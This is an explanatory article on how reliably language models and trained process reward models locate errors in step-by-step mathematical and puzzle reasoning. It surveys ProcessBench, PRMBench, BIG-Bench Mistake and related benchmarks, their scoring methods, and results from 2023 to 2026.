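# General-purpose language models as step-level verifiers: how reliably they locate errors in reasoning chains

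## What is step-level verification, and how is it scored?

Step-level verification means checking a worked solution one step at a time to find out whether the reasoning is correct and, if not, where it goes wrong. The solutions mostly come from large language models, which usually write out intermediate steps before stating the result of a mathematics problem. Researchers call this sequence of steps a reasoning chain, a trace or a chain of thought. People can check the steps, but few are able to check olympiad mathematics and they work slowly, so a second language model often acts as the verifier.

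Developers use verifiers in two ways. They generate many solutions to one problem and keep the one the verifier rates highest, or they reward a model during training for steps that pass. A longer-term use is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that are too hard for most people to check unaided. How far anyone should trust a verifier in these roles depends on its error rates, and published error rates depend on how researchers define a step and an error.

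### Checking the answer versus checking the steps

The easiest way to check a solution is to compare its final answer with a known one, which a short program can do, but this ignores the reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained verifiers at OpenAI in two ways, which correspond to checking the answer and checking the steps. One verifier was trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer (outcome supervision), and the other on human labels for the individual steps (process supervision).

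Checking only the final answer misses solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens by having experts look for faulty steps in solutions whose final answers were correct. They found faulty steps in 3.5% of such solutions for GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 18.8% for MATH (competition problems). The share rose to 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, both of which reach olympiad level. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and stronger models may well do better. Answer checking also can't be used on many proofs, because they have no final answer to compare.

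Researchers have to choose how to divide a solution into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve models that varied widely in how often they broke lines, so they removed the line breaks and had another language model insert new ones at logically complete points. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, instructed their models to mark where each step began and ended. The choice affects the scores because a solution cut into four long steps has fewer possible locations for the error than the same solution cut into fifteen short ones.

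Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications, and otherwise to use their own expertise. Lightman and colleagues had human labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea, and whoever uses the data can decide later whether to treat those steps as positive or negative. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes redundancy among the faults that a verifier should flag, although a redundant step can be true.

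### The kinds of verifier

Every verifier receives the problem and a solution divided into steps. It usually does not receive the correct answer. (The human annotators of ProcessBench did have reference solutions, because even doctoral-level mathematicians hesitated without them.) Verifiers differ in their training and their output.

A general-purpose model is a language model that has not been specially trained to verify reasoning. When it is instructed to judge the steps of a solution, it becomes a prompted critic, often called an "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature. It writes a review of the steps in ordinary text, ending with a verdict in the format the instructions specify. Some of these critics are reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer.

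A dedicated verifier is a model trained specifically for verification. The best-known kind is the process reward model (PRM), which gives each step a score or a correctness label. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call the classic form discriminative, meaning a classifier that reads the solution and assigns a number to every step without explanation. It takes little compute to run because it needs only one pass over the solution. However, it uses the same fixed amount of computation on easy and hard steps, and readers can't see why a score is low.

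A generative PRM writes out its own reasoning before it judges a step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the two stages as "think" and "judge". The formats in *ScalePRM* (2025) make the difference easy to see. For a solution with n steps:

- An outcome model returns y, a single Yes or No on the final answer.
- A PRM returns (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, y), where each v is "correct" or "incorrect".
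- A PRM that reasons first returns ((τ₁, v₁), (τ₂, v₂), …, (τₙ, vₙ), y), where each τ is a written rationale.

A verifier that writes its judgments as text can still produce numeric scores. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a step score can come from the probability that the model assigns to the word "correct". The same approach works for whole solutions. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), the verifier writes a critique before it decides whether the solution is right, and the researchers average the scores from several critiques because different lines of reasoning can lead to different verdicts.

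The terms for prompted and trained verifiers overlap. Khalifa and colleagues discuss prompted critics as a kind of generative PRM because both write their verdicts as text. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, also puts general judges and specially trained ones in one generative class. That grouping makes sense for questions about output format, but it is unhelpful for judging whether special training is worthwhile. For that purpose, it is clearer to reserve the name "generative PRM" for trained verifiers.

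### A flawed solution to a cosine problem

ProcessBench contains a short problem on which to compare them. Find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote a solution that runs as follows in condensed form, with the steps counted from 0 as is usual on this benchmark:

- Step 0. Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any integer k.
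- Step 1. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3. Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which gives n = 28.

Step 2 is wrong because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, not cos θ. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ). Hence cos 208° = cos 152°, and the correct answer is n = 152. Numerically, cos 208° and cos 152° are both about −0.883, while cos 28° is about +0.883.

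An answer check compares 28 with 152 and can return only "incorrect". An outcome model has no answer key, but if it works well, it returns a "No" or a single low score.

For a four-step solution, a PRM returns four scores, such as 0.98, 0.97, 0.12 and 0.30 (invented figures). With a cut-off of 0.5, the first step to score below it is step 2, counting from 0. Zheng and colleagues use essentially this method to turn PRM scores into an error location. For PRMs with graded scores, they chose the cut-off that worked best on the GSM8K problems and applied it to all the others. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to get one score for the whole solution, the estimated probability that every step is correct, which is about 0.03 in this example.

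A generative PRM would return an argument and a verdict for each step. For step 2, it might note the missing minus sign and label the step "incorrect". Khalifa and colleagues print a real output for a different, error-free solution, in which a 4 × 2 × 2 block loses a unit cube from one corner. The cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones, so the surface area stays at 40. Their verifier rechecks this point several times before it labels all four steps correct.

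Zheng and colleagues print the reply to the cosine problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model used as a prompted critic. The model works through the solution in order. At the symmetry claim, it lists several related identities without settling the question, then tries θ = 30°. Since cos 150° = −√3/2 and cos 30° = √3/2, the claimed identity fails, and the reply ends with the number 2. A reader can check this argument in a few seconds, unlike a bare score of 0.12.

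### Three tasks

Researchers test verifiers on three tasks, and a score on one is a poor guide to the score on another. Pandit and colleagues use all three. The most detailed task is to label every step as right or wrong. In the first-error task, which ProcessBench uses, the verifier identifies the earliest wrong step or, by convention, answers −1 if there is none. The least detailed task is to judge the solution as a whole, which counts as wrong if any step is wrong.

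Suppose a verifier marks steps 0, 1 and 2 of the cosine solution as right and step 3 as wrong. Its score depends on the task. If the task is to judge the whole solution, the verifier gets full marks, because it correctly found the solution flawed. If the task is to find the first error, it gets no marks, because it chose step 3 and the first error is step 2. If each step is scored separately, it gets 75%, because three of its four labels are right, provided that step 3 counts as wrong.

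If a model labels every step, the answers to the other two tasks can be derived from those labels, but its score can differ from the one it gets when asked directly. Pandit and colleagues tested the same models both ways on finding the first error, and for some models the two scores differed by more than ten points.

### What to do with the steps after an error

Step 3 of the cosine solution is hard to label because the statement cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true but useless. The angle −28° appears only because of the mistake in step 2. Zheng and colleagues describe the general case, in which a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3 and the later steps apply valid algebraic rules to the incorrect value. Whether those steps count as correct depends on the definition of "correct", and researchers have defined it in three ways.

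Lightman and colleagues labelled the steps of each solution only up to and including the first wrong one. They did this partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because the step labels for a flawed solution then add only the location of the first mistake to the overall verdict. Locating that mistake also takes little extra work, since a labeller without an answer key already has to look for it to judge whether the solution is correct. ProcessBench follows the same convention, which doesn't test whether a verifier would catch a second, independent error later in the solution.

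Pandit and colleagues did label the later steps, and they told annotators to count anything derived from an error as wrong. In an example from their instructions, step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Step 2 counts as incorrect even though its addition is right. By this rule, step 3 of the cosine solution is also wrong. They took the idea from mathematics competitions, where only a fully correct solution earns full points. However, one early error can produce a long run of "wrong" steps, and a verifier that judges each step on its own loses a point on each one.

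Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdvancedMathBench* that labeling only the first error in a model's long proof may record the wrong one, because the earliest error is often trivial and the flaw that invalidates the proof comes later. Their annotators read the whole proof and separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable errors, which a small correction would fix.

Kong and colleagues give the example of a proof that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a fixed area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes two conventions for the direction of the normal vector, which flips the sign of the curvature but does no other harm. In step 9, the only curve that meets a necessary condition for a minimum is taken to be the minimum, without any proof that a minimum exists. A first-error label would be 5. They instead record a recoverable error at step 5 and a fatal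 one at step 9, which is closer to what a mathematician would want to know.

In their scheme, annotators read the whole proof, but the recorded step labels stop at the first fatal error because the argument has already failed by then. A proof that contains only recoverable errors still counts as incorrect when they score a verifier. A verifier that detects a recoverable error but accepts the proof is therefore marked wrong, though this rule is debatable. The three conventions can assign different labels to the same text, so error rates from benchmarks that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

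### Natural and injected errors

A benchmark needs flawed solutions, and their source matters at least as much as their labelling. Natural errors are those that models make on their own while trying to solve a problem. They take a lot of work to label because nobody knows in advance where they are. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three experts read each solution, added up to two more if they disagreed, and kept the solution only if three experts gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of human labour for 200 solutions, with the first grading of each taking 90 minutes on average.

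The alternative is to insert errors into correct solutions. To build PRMBench, Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K, the set of human step labels released by Lightman and colleagues, and had the general-purpose model GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a chosen type of error. This method is cheap, identifies the error's location without separate annotation, and lets researchers compare types of error in roughly equal numbers. PRMBench has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, far more than people could feasibly annotate from scratch at the pace of Hard2Verify.

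Injected errors may not look like errors that a model would make. One PRMBench item asks for the product (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8), which equals 1/8. The solution correctly reaches sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), but steps 8 to 13 (counted from 1 here) then apply a formula for the sum of two sines, although the problem has a product, and arrive at √2. Step 14 is a comment that this does not help. Step 15 returns to the product and gets 1/8, and step 16 reads "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x," which a model would not write if it had not noticed its mistake.

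The labels on this item are a little strange too. Step 9 is labeled "wrong" although it only states the sum-to-product identity, which is true, and step 16, which mentions "the mistake", is labeled "correct". One odd item does not discredit a benchmark, and volunteers who checked a tenth of the set for Song and colleagues found over 92% of the modifications correct and reasonable. But if that sample was representative, the full set could still contain close to 500 doubtful items.

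Natural errors have their own bias. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which experts could not agree, which favours errors that experts can agree on and, they acknowledge, may have removed particularly hard problems. A natural benchmark also becomes outdated, because its errors come from the models that wrote the solutions, and a verifier that can find the errors of a small 2024 model may not find those of a much stronger one.

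### From verdicts to scores

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct items it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed items it catches. An item can be a step or a whole solution, depending on the task. In the first-error task, catching an error means naming the step where the first error occurs, so the verifier that answered 3 for the cosine solution gets no credit, even though it detected an error.

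Accepting a flawed item is a missed error, and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. These terms are less ambiguous than "false positive" and "false negative", which change meaning from paper to paper. Kong and colleagues use "false negative" for a valid proof that the verifier rejects, but if the goal is to detect errors, the same term would mean an error that the verifier misses. Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" for a solution with the right answer and wrong reasoning.

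Why not simply report the percentage of correct verdicts? Because that number depends on the mix of items. In Hard2Verify, 1,080 of the 1,860 steps are correct, so a verifier that accepts everything is right 58% of the time. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench only 241 of 1,000 solutions are free of errors, and the same useless verifier would be right 24% of the time. To get around this, researchers compute TPR and TNR separately and then combine them in one of two ways:

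- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2
- Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number, and it is zero if either number is zero. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100 and a TNR of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 50 even though it catches no errors, while its balanced F1 is 0. A verifier with a TPR of 90 and a TNR of 40 has a balanced accuracy of (90 + 40) / 2 = 65 and a balanced F1 of (2 × 90 × 40) / (90 + 40), or about 55.4.

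| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 90 | 40 | 65 | 55.4 |
| Even | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Harsh | 40 | 90 | 65 | 55.4 |

The first two rows show over-acceptance, where the verifier calls nearly everything correct and so has a high TPR and a low TNR. Balanced F1 exposes this better than balanced accuracy does, but neither score distinguishes the lenient verifier from the harsh one. They behave very differently in practice, since the lenient one misses 60% of flawed items, while the harsh one misses only 10% but wrongly flags 60% of sound ones. Anyone who wants to use a verifier rather than rank it therefore needs to look at both TPR and TNR.

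Zheng and colleagues call their harmonic mean "F1", as do many who report ProcessBench results. In most of machine learning, F1 is instead the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of the verifier's positive verdicts that are right, and unlike the ProcessBench score, it depends on the mix of items. The headline score on PRMBench is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps, so a 65 on PRMBench is not comparable to a 65 on ProcessBench.

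### What blind guessing would score

A verifier that answers a yes/no question about each step by tossing a coin has a TPR and a TNR of 50, so both combined scores are also 50. Song and colleagues list a random baseline of 50 for their step labels, which is appropriate. Pandit and colleagues use the same baseline, 50% on both rates, when they discuss the first-error task.

It is much too high there. Their solutions have about nine steps on average (1,860 steps in 200 solutions). A nine-step solution has ten possible answers, one for each step and one for "no error". Someone who picks among the ten at random is right 10% of the time, whether or not the solution contains an error, so TPR, TNR, balanced accuracy and balanced F1 are all 10.

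A guesser that answers "no error" with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine steps at random does not do much better. Its TPR is p and, if errors are spread evenly over the steps, its TNR is (1 − p)/9. Balanced F1 is then highest at p = 1/4, where it reaches 12.5. Real errors cluster at certain positions, but even if a quarter of all errors fell on one step, a guesser who knew this and always picked that step when not answering "no error" could score at most about 22. Tossing a coin for every step and reporting the first "wrong" is far worse, because a flawless nine-step solution is then accepted with a probability of 1 in 512.

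A 50% "chance" line assumes a yes/no question, but in the first-error task the verifier has to locate the first error. Pandit and colleagues describe one PRM with a balanced F1 of about 37 as well below random guessing. That score is much better than guessing would achieve on this task, though hardly good enough to rely on.

The baseline for balanced accuracy is 50, because a verifier that always answers "no error" gets that score on every task, including the first-error task. By this measure, a verifier that scores below 50 does worse than one that accepts every solution, even if it scores far above random picking.

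### The main benchmarks

The oldest benchmark in the table below is BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of logical mistakes made by language models, which researchers from Cambridge and Google released with *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) lists the benchmark's five tasks: Dyck languages (closing a string of brackets in the right order), logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, tracking shuffled objects and word sorting. The main sets of the other four benchmarks consist of mathematics. The verification part of AdvancedMathBench is called VerifierBench.

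| Benchmark | Year | Domain | Size | Source of errors | Type of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake | 2023 | Logic, arithmetic and symbol manipulation | 5 tasks | Natural | First error |
| ProcessBench | 2024 | Mathematics, grade school to olympiad | 3,400 solutions | Natural | First error |
| PRMBench | 2025 | Competition mathematics | 6,216 items, 83,456 step labels | Injected, mostly by GPT-4o | Every step |
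| Hard2Verify | 2025 | Olympiad mathematics, mostly open-ended | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps | Natural | Every step; anything derived from an error is wrong |
| VerifierBench (AdvancedMathBench) | 2026 | Undergraduate and doctoral-exam proofs | 888 proofs | Natural | First fatal error, plus recoverable errors before it |

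## Where did the claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors come from, and does it still hold?

The claim dates from late 2023, when two groups, both with members at Google, published experiments about a month apart. Earlier papers had reported that a language model could improve its answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this still worked when the model had only its own judgment to rely on, a setting they call intrinsic self-correction.

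### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang and colleagues prompted each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. They ran up to two rounds of review. GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. The accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round.

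The experiments used at most 200 questions per dataset for every model except GPT-3.5, so a drop of a point or two means little. But scores consistently fell, and rewording the review instruction didn't change that.

Earlier studies had found gains from self-correction because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right. Under this setup, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the correct answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first GSM8K answer about three times in four, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

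Final accuracy is an imprecise test of that conclusion, because when a wrong answer stays wrong, the model may have either missed the error, or noticed it and failed to fix it.

### The BIG-Bench Mistake experiment

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* tested error finding separately from error correction. PaLM 2 Unicorn, then one of Google's largest models, wrote 2,186 step-by-step solutions to the five kinds of puzzle in BIG-Bench Mistake. The puzzles were chosen because PaLM 2 was bad at them and people without expert knowledge could check the solutions.

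In one trace, the task is to put the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity in alphabetical order. The fourth step lists credulity, phone, ponderosa and omits hypochlorite. The correct label is 4, even though the fifth step puts the missing word back and gives the right answer.

For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise checked each trace. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement). Traces for the bracket-closing task, Dyck languages, follow a nearly fixed format, so the researchers wrote a program that generated the correct steps and compared them with the model's.

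The benchmark consists mostly of traces with wrong answers, chosen to make the best use of the annotators' time. Of the 1,200 traces that people labelled, 1,058 contain a mistake, including 294 of the 300 for logical deduction. Overall accuracy on this benchmark therefore mostly measures the true negative rate and is little affected by false alarms.

The researchers tried three ways of prompting, each with three worked examples:

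- Whole trace: the model reads the full solution and returns the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there is none.
- Yes/no at each step: the model sees the solution up to one step and judges that step in a single word. The researchers repeat this for every step and take the first "No" as the location.
- Reasoning at each step: the procedure is the same, but the model writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

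GPT-4 did best of the five models, averaging 52.87% accuracy over the five tasks when it answered yes or no at each step. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed below 15% with every prompt. Untrained people found the mistakes and agreed on where they were, so the models' results were poor, and these results are the main basis for the claim in the title.

The researchers also published separate scores for sound and flawed traces. Averaged over the five tasks, GPT-4's figures are as follows.

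| Prompt | Sound traces accepted (TPR, %) | Flawed traces located (TNR, %) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 84 | 35 | 39.8 |
| Yes/no at each step | 78 | 50 | 52.9 |
| Reasoning at each step | 36 | 44 | 43.4 |

Asking GPT-4 to reason about each step made it reject most of the sound traces. Its true positive rate, the share of sound traces it accepted, averaged 36% across tasks. That average is somewhat unfair because it includes a zero on logical deduction, which had six sound traces. Without that task, the rate still falls from 81% with the whole-trace prompt to 45% with reasoning at each step.

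The researchers suspect that the number of outputs is the cause, since each additional judgment is another chance for a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it would accept about 77% of error-free five-step solutions but only 28% of those with 24.5 steps, the average length of the Dyck traces.

GPT-3.5-Turbo had the opposite fault, accepting traces too readily. With the whole-trace prompt, it located the error in fewer than 1.3% of the flawed traces on every task, but accepted more than 95% of the sound ones on four of the five tasks.

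Detecting that a trace contains a mistake is easier than identifying the step where it occurs, but GPT-4 was unimpressive at this too. The researchers used its outputs to predict whether each final answer was wrong, and scored the predictions with a weighted F1. Predicting that every answer is wrong would score 78. With yes/no prompts at each step, GPT-4 beat that baseline on four of the five tasks, by 1 to 8 points.

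### Fixing an error once its location is known

To test correction separately, the researchers used a method they call backtracking. They told PaLM 2 Unicorn where the first mistake in its own trace was. The model kept everything before that step and wrote up to eight new versions of the step, with more randomness than before, until one differed from the original. It then continued from the new step to an answer.

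When the researchers told the model where the mistake was, it corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. When they gave it a random location instead, it corrected 5% to 22%, so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain. The researchers concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction.

"Can correct them" is still a generous summary, because on every task more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the exact location of the error. The version published at a conference in 2024 added an important qualification to the title: "given the error location".

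Backtracking also damaged some right answers, since a trace can contain a mistake and still end correctly. On the task of tracking shuffled objects, it repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. A model that already solved more than about 87% of these puzzles would therefore lose accuracy by backtracking. (The 6.7% is three traces out of 45, so the break-even point is very rough.)

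To find out how accurate a verifier must be for this to work, the researchers simulated verifiers that gave the true location some of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, the gains outweighed the losses once the verifier was right about 60% to 70% of the time. None of the prompted models of 2023 reached that level on average.

### A small classifier trained on other tasks

The researchers then fine-tuned PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, as a verifier that labels single steps as right or wrong. In each run, they trained it on four tasks and tested it on the fifth. The table compares its accuracy (%) at locating the first mistake with Unicorn's accuracy using two of the prompts.

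| Held-out task | Otter, trained | Unicorn, whole trace | Unicorn, yes/no at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 37.7 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| Logical deduction | 6.0 | 6.7 | 38.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 26.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 |
| Dyck languages | 33.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 |

The published comparison uses the whole-trace prompt, and the small classifier scores higher on four of the five tasks. But the classifier judges one step at a time, so the step-level prompt is a fairer comparison. The classifier also scores higher than that prompt on four tasks, but it scores so much lower on logical deduction that the averages are close, at 25.1 for the classifier and 23.7 for Unicorn. Unicorn was also judging traces it had generated, which the researchers warn may bias its scores.

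With a little training on unrelated puzzles, a small classifier matched a much larger model from the same family. This does not show that trained verifiers beat prompted models in general, because GPT-4, with no training for the task, scored about twice as high as the classifier. The classifier also fell well short of the accuracy that backtracking needs.

### The 2026 rerun

In 2026, researchers in Munich reran BIG-Bench Mistake for *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, this time mostly on reasoning models. The results were much better than in 2023. OpenAI's o3 averaged 83.7%, and several open models that fit on a single large server did well on at least some tasks.

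In the table below, the first GPT-4 column gives the figures the Munich researchers published. The second gives GPT-4's best result on each task across the three prompts in the original study. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B are open reasoning models with about 70 and 32 billion parameters.

| Task | GPT-4, whole trace | GPT-4, best prompt | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
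| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 44.3 | 35.8 | 66.7 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 25.0 | 66.9 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 78.3 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 86.8 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 29.2 | 53.2 | 64.3 |

The printed GPT-4 figures match the original whole-trace results, which were GPT-4's weakest overall, so part of the gap between GPT-4 and o3 comes from the prompt. The average gap is 44 points using the printed figures, but falls to 26 when o3 is compared with GPT-4's best prompt for each task. On shuffled objects, o3's lead almost disappears in that second comparison because GPT-4 had already reached 90.7% in 2023 when it reasoned about each step.

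The comparison favors GPT-4. Its scores come from the best prompt for each task, chosen after seeing the results, and it had three worked examples, whereas the reasoning models had none. The 26-point lead over GPT-4 is therefore a real improvement. On four of the five tasks, o3 is also comfortably above the 60% to 70% that backtracking needed in the simulation, although PaLM 2 made the corrections there.

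Reasoning training accounts for only some of the improvement. The Munich researchers tested two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, one of which reasons at length before answering. On multistep arithmetic the two versions score 76.4% and 76.0%, both far above GPT-4's 44.0%, and they also score almost the same as each other on shuffled objects. On word sorting, however, the reasoning version scores 50.8% and the other 2.8%.

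The dataset has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen some of the labels in training. This seems unlikely to explain most of the gain, since memorised labels should have helped on word sorting too.

### Why word sorting and some open models lag

No one seems to have identified why word-sorting scores are low. Length alone does not explain it, because word-sorting traces average 11.7 steps, about half as many as the Dyck traces, on which o3 scores 88.7%.

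The rules for what counts as a mistake may be part of the answer. In the hypochlorite example, a reader could reasonably treat the missing word as a shortcut, because the next step restores it. The human annotators had written guidelines and GPT-4 had worked examples, but the reasoning models had no guidance on how strict to be. Rerunning them with the worked examples would test this. The rules can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 had the examples and still reached only 44.3%.

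Size is also not the main reason that some open models lag. R1-Distill-Llama-70B scores 25.0% on logical deduction, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with only 14 billion parameters, scores 65.6%. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models by training existing open models on the outputs of R1, its larger reasoning model. Apart from the smallest, they do well on arithmetic and shuffled objects and badly on the other three tasks. Perhaps they learned R1's skill at calculation more readily than its habit of checking each step against the rules of a puzzle, but the scores alone can't confirm that. Size does help within the R1-Distill family. On Dyck languages, accuracy rises from 9.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version to 42.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

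### Other results on the bracket task

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reused the Dyck traces in a wider test of reasoning. GPT-4o correctly located the first mistake, or recognized that there was none, in 8.0% of 200 traces, compared with 56.0% for DeepSeek R1 and 55.0% for o3-mini. The paper's word-sorting score doesn't show how well models find errors in word sorting, because it also includes a different task, sorting by an altered alphabet. The 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored 18.0% on the Dyck traces, against 42.4% in the Munich rerun, which shows how much a score can depend on the prompt, the sample and the limits on output length.

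Kazemi and colleagues also looked at cases where a model flagged the wrong step in a flawed trace. For each of the four models they examined, at least 94.9% of these wrong flags were on a step after the first mistake, rather than on a correct step before it. Some of this pattern is expected, because an early mistake leaves many later steps that a model could wrongly guess.

Prompting still matters a great deal for newer models. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained a small model to write better instructions for a larger one, without changing the larger model's weights. On the bracket task, the new instructions raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63% to 91%. This 28-point gain is about the same as GPT-4's on that task in 2023, when researchers asked it about single steps instead of the whole trace.

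The instructions that worked told the model to distrust the trace, work out the correct list of open brackets itself and compare that list with the trace. When Sayana and colleagues gave them to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it improved only from 72.5% to 80.0%, and the smaller Flash-Lite gained 5 points. The test set had fewer than 50 items, and the researchers had tuned the instructions on other labelled examples of the same task, so a user with an ordinary prompt shouldn't expect 91%.

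### What survives of the claim

The claim was fair for the models of 2023, though slightly overstated for GPT-4, whose accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. It is no longer true of language models in general on these five tasks. The best reasoning model in the rerun, o3, finds the first mistake more than 80% of the time on four of them, and stronger models have come out since its release in 2025.

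The second half of the original argument, that finding mistakes is the bottleneck in self-correction, has also become less certain. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that the most common point of failure in the process depends on the task and the model. It also reports that a model asked to revise an answer without new information in effect just generates another one.

Evidence on self-correction as a whole is mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains even without outside feedback, while *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect varies by task. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of open models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued, even without training for long reasoning.

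The Munich researchers ran a similar test on logic puzzles that all their models had already solved. After they inserted one wrong step, QwQ-32B still reached the right answer 99.8% of the time, but the smallest R1-Distill model only 63.4%. However, models correct errors from outside, like these planted ones, more readily than the same kind of error in their own output, according to earlier work on this "blind spot" described in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026).

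All five tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake are puzzles that a patient person can check without training, and a short program can label most of the Dyck traces. Success on these tasks shows that current models can follow a procedure and notice where a solution departs from it. Finding a false lemma in an olympiad solution also takes mathematical knowledge, which ProcessBench and later benchmarks test more directly.

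## Do trained step verifiers beat prompted general models on competition mathematics?

Trained step verifiers, or process reward models (PRMs), mostly do not beat prompted general models that are strong reasoning models. On ProcessBench, the PRMs available in 2024 scored below GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt, and the leading PRMs since then still score below o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. On PRMBench, PRMs and prompted general models scored almost the same in early 2025. A newer PRM has since outscored those prompted models, but that comparison did not include current ones.

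### The solutions in ProcessBench and their labels

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from four public test sets: 400 for GSM8K and 1,000 each for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues generated them with twelve open Qwen and Llama models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The weaker models wrote none of the olympiad solutions. In each set, half of the solutions reach the right final answer.

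The annotators had to pass a qualifying exam and had reference solutions to consult. About 30% of the solutions they labeled were discarded because no three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on a label.

Discarding solutions that the experts disagreed on makes ProcessBench's labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the benchmark easier. A verifier in real use will encounter such solutions, so its ProcessBench score probably overstates how well it would do on unfiltered solutions from the same models.

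The annotators had reference solutions that the verifier does not get, which puts it at a disadvantage. A high score means that its judgments largely matched those of experts who knew the answer. This is a sensible target, but nobody knows how well the same experts would have done without the references. The references may also have drawn their attention to places where a solution departed from the standard approach.

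Zheng and colleagues removed from ProcessBench the few solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong final answer but no step that the annotators considered wrong, so every remaining wrong answer comes with a wrong step. A model that can solve the problem can tell at once that a solution with a different answer is flawed, but it still has to find the wrong step to get credit.

### Right answers with wrong steps

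Zheng and colleagues report that 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a right final answer (259 of 500) contain a wrong step. On GSM8K, the share is 3.5% (7 of 200). The share rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the rest.

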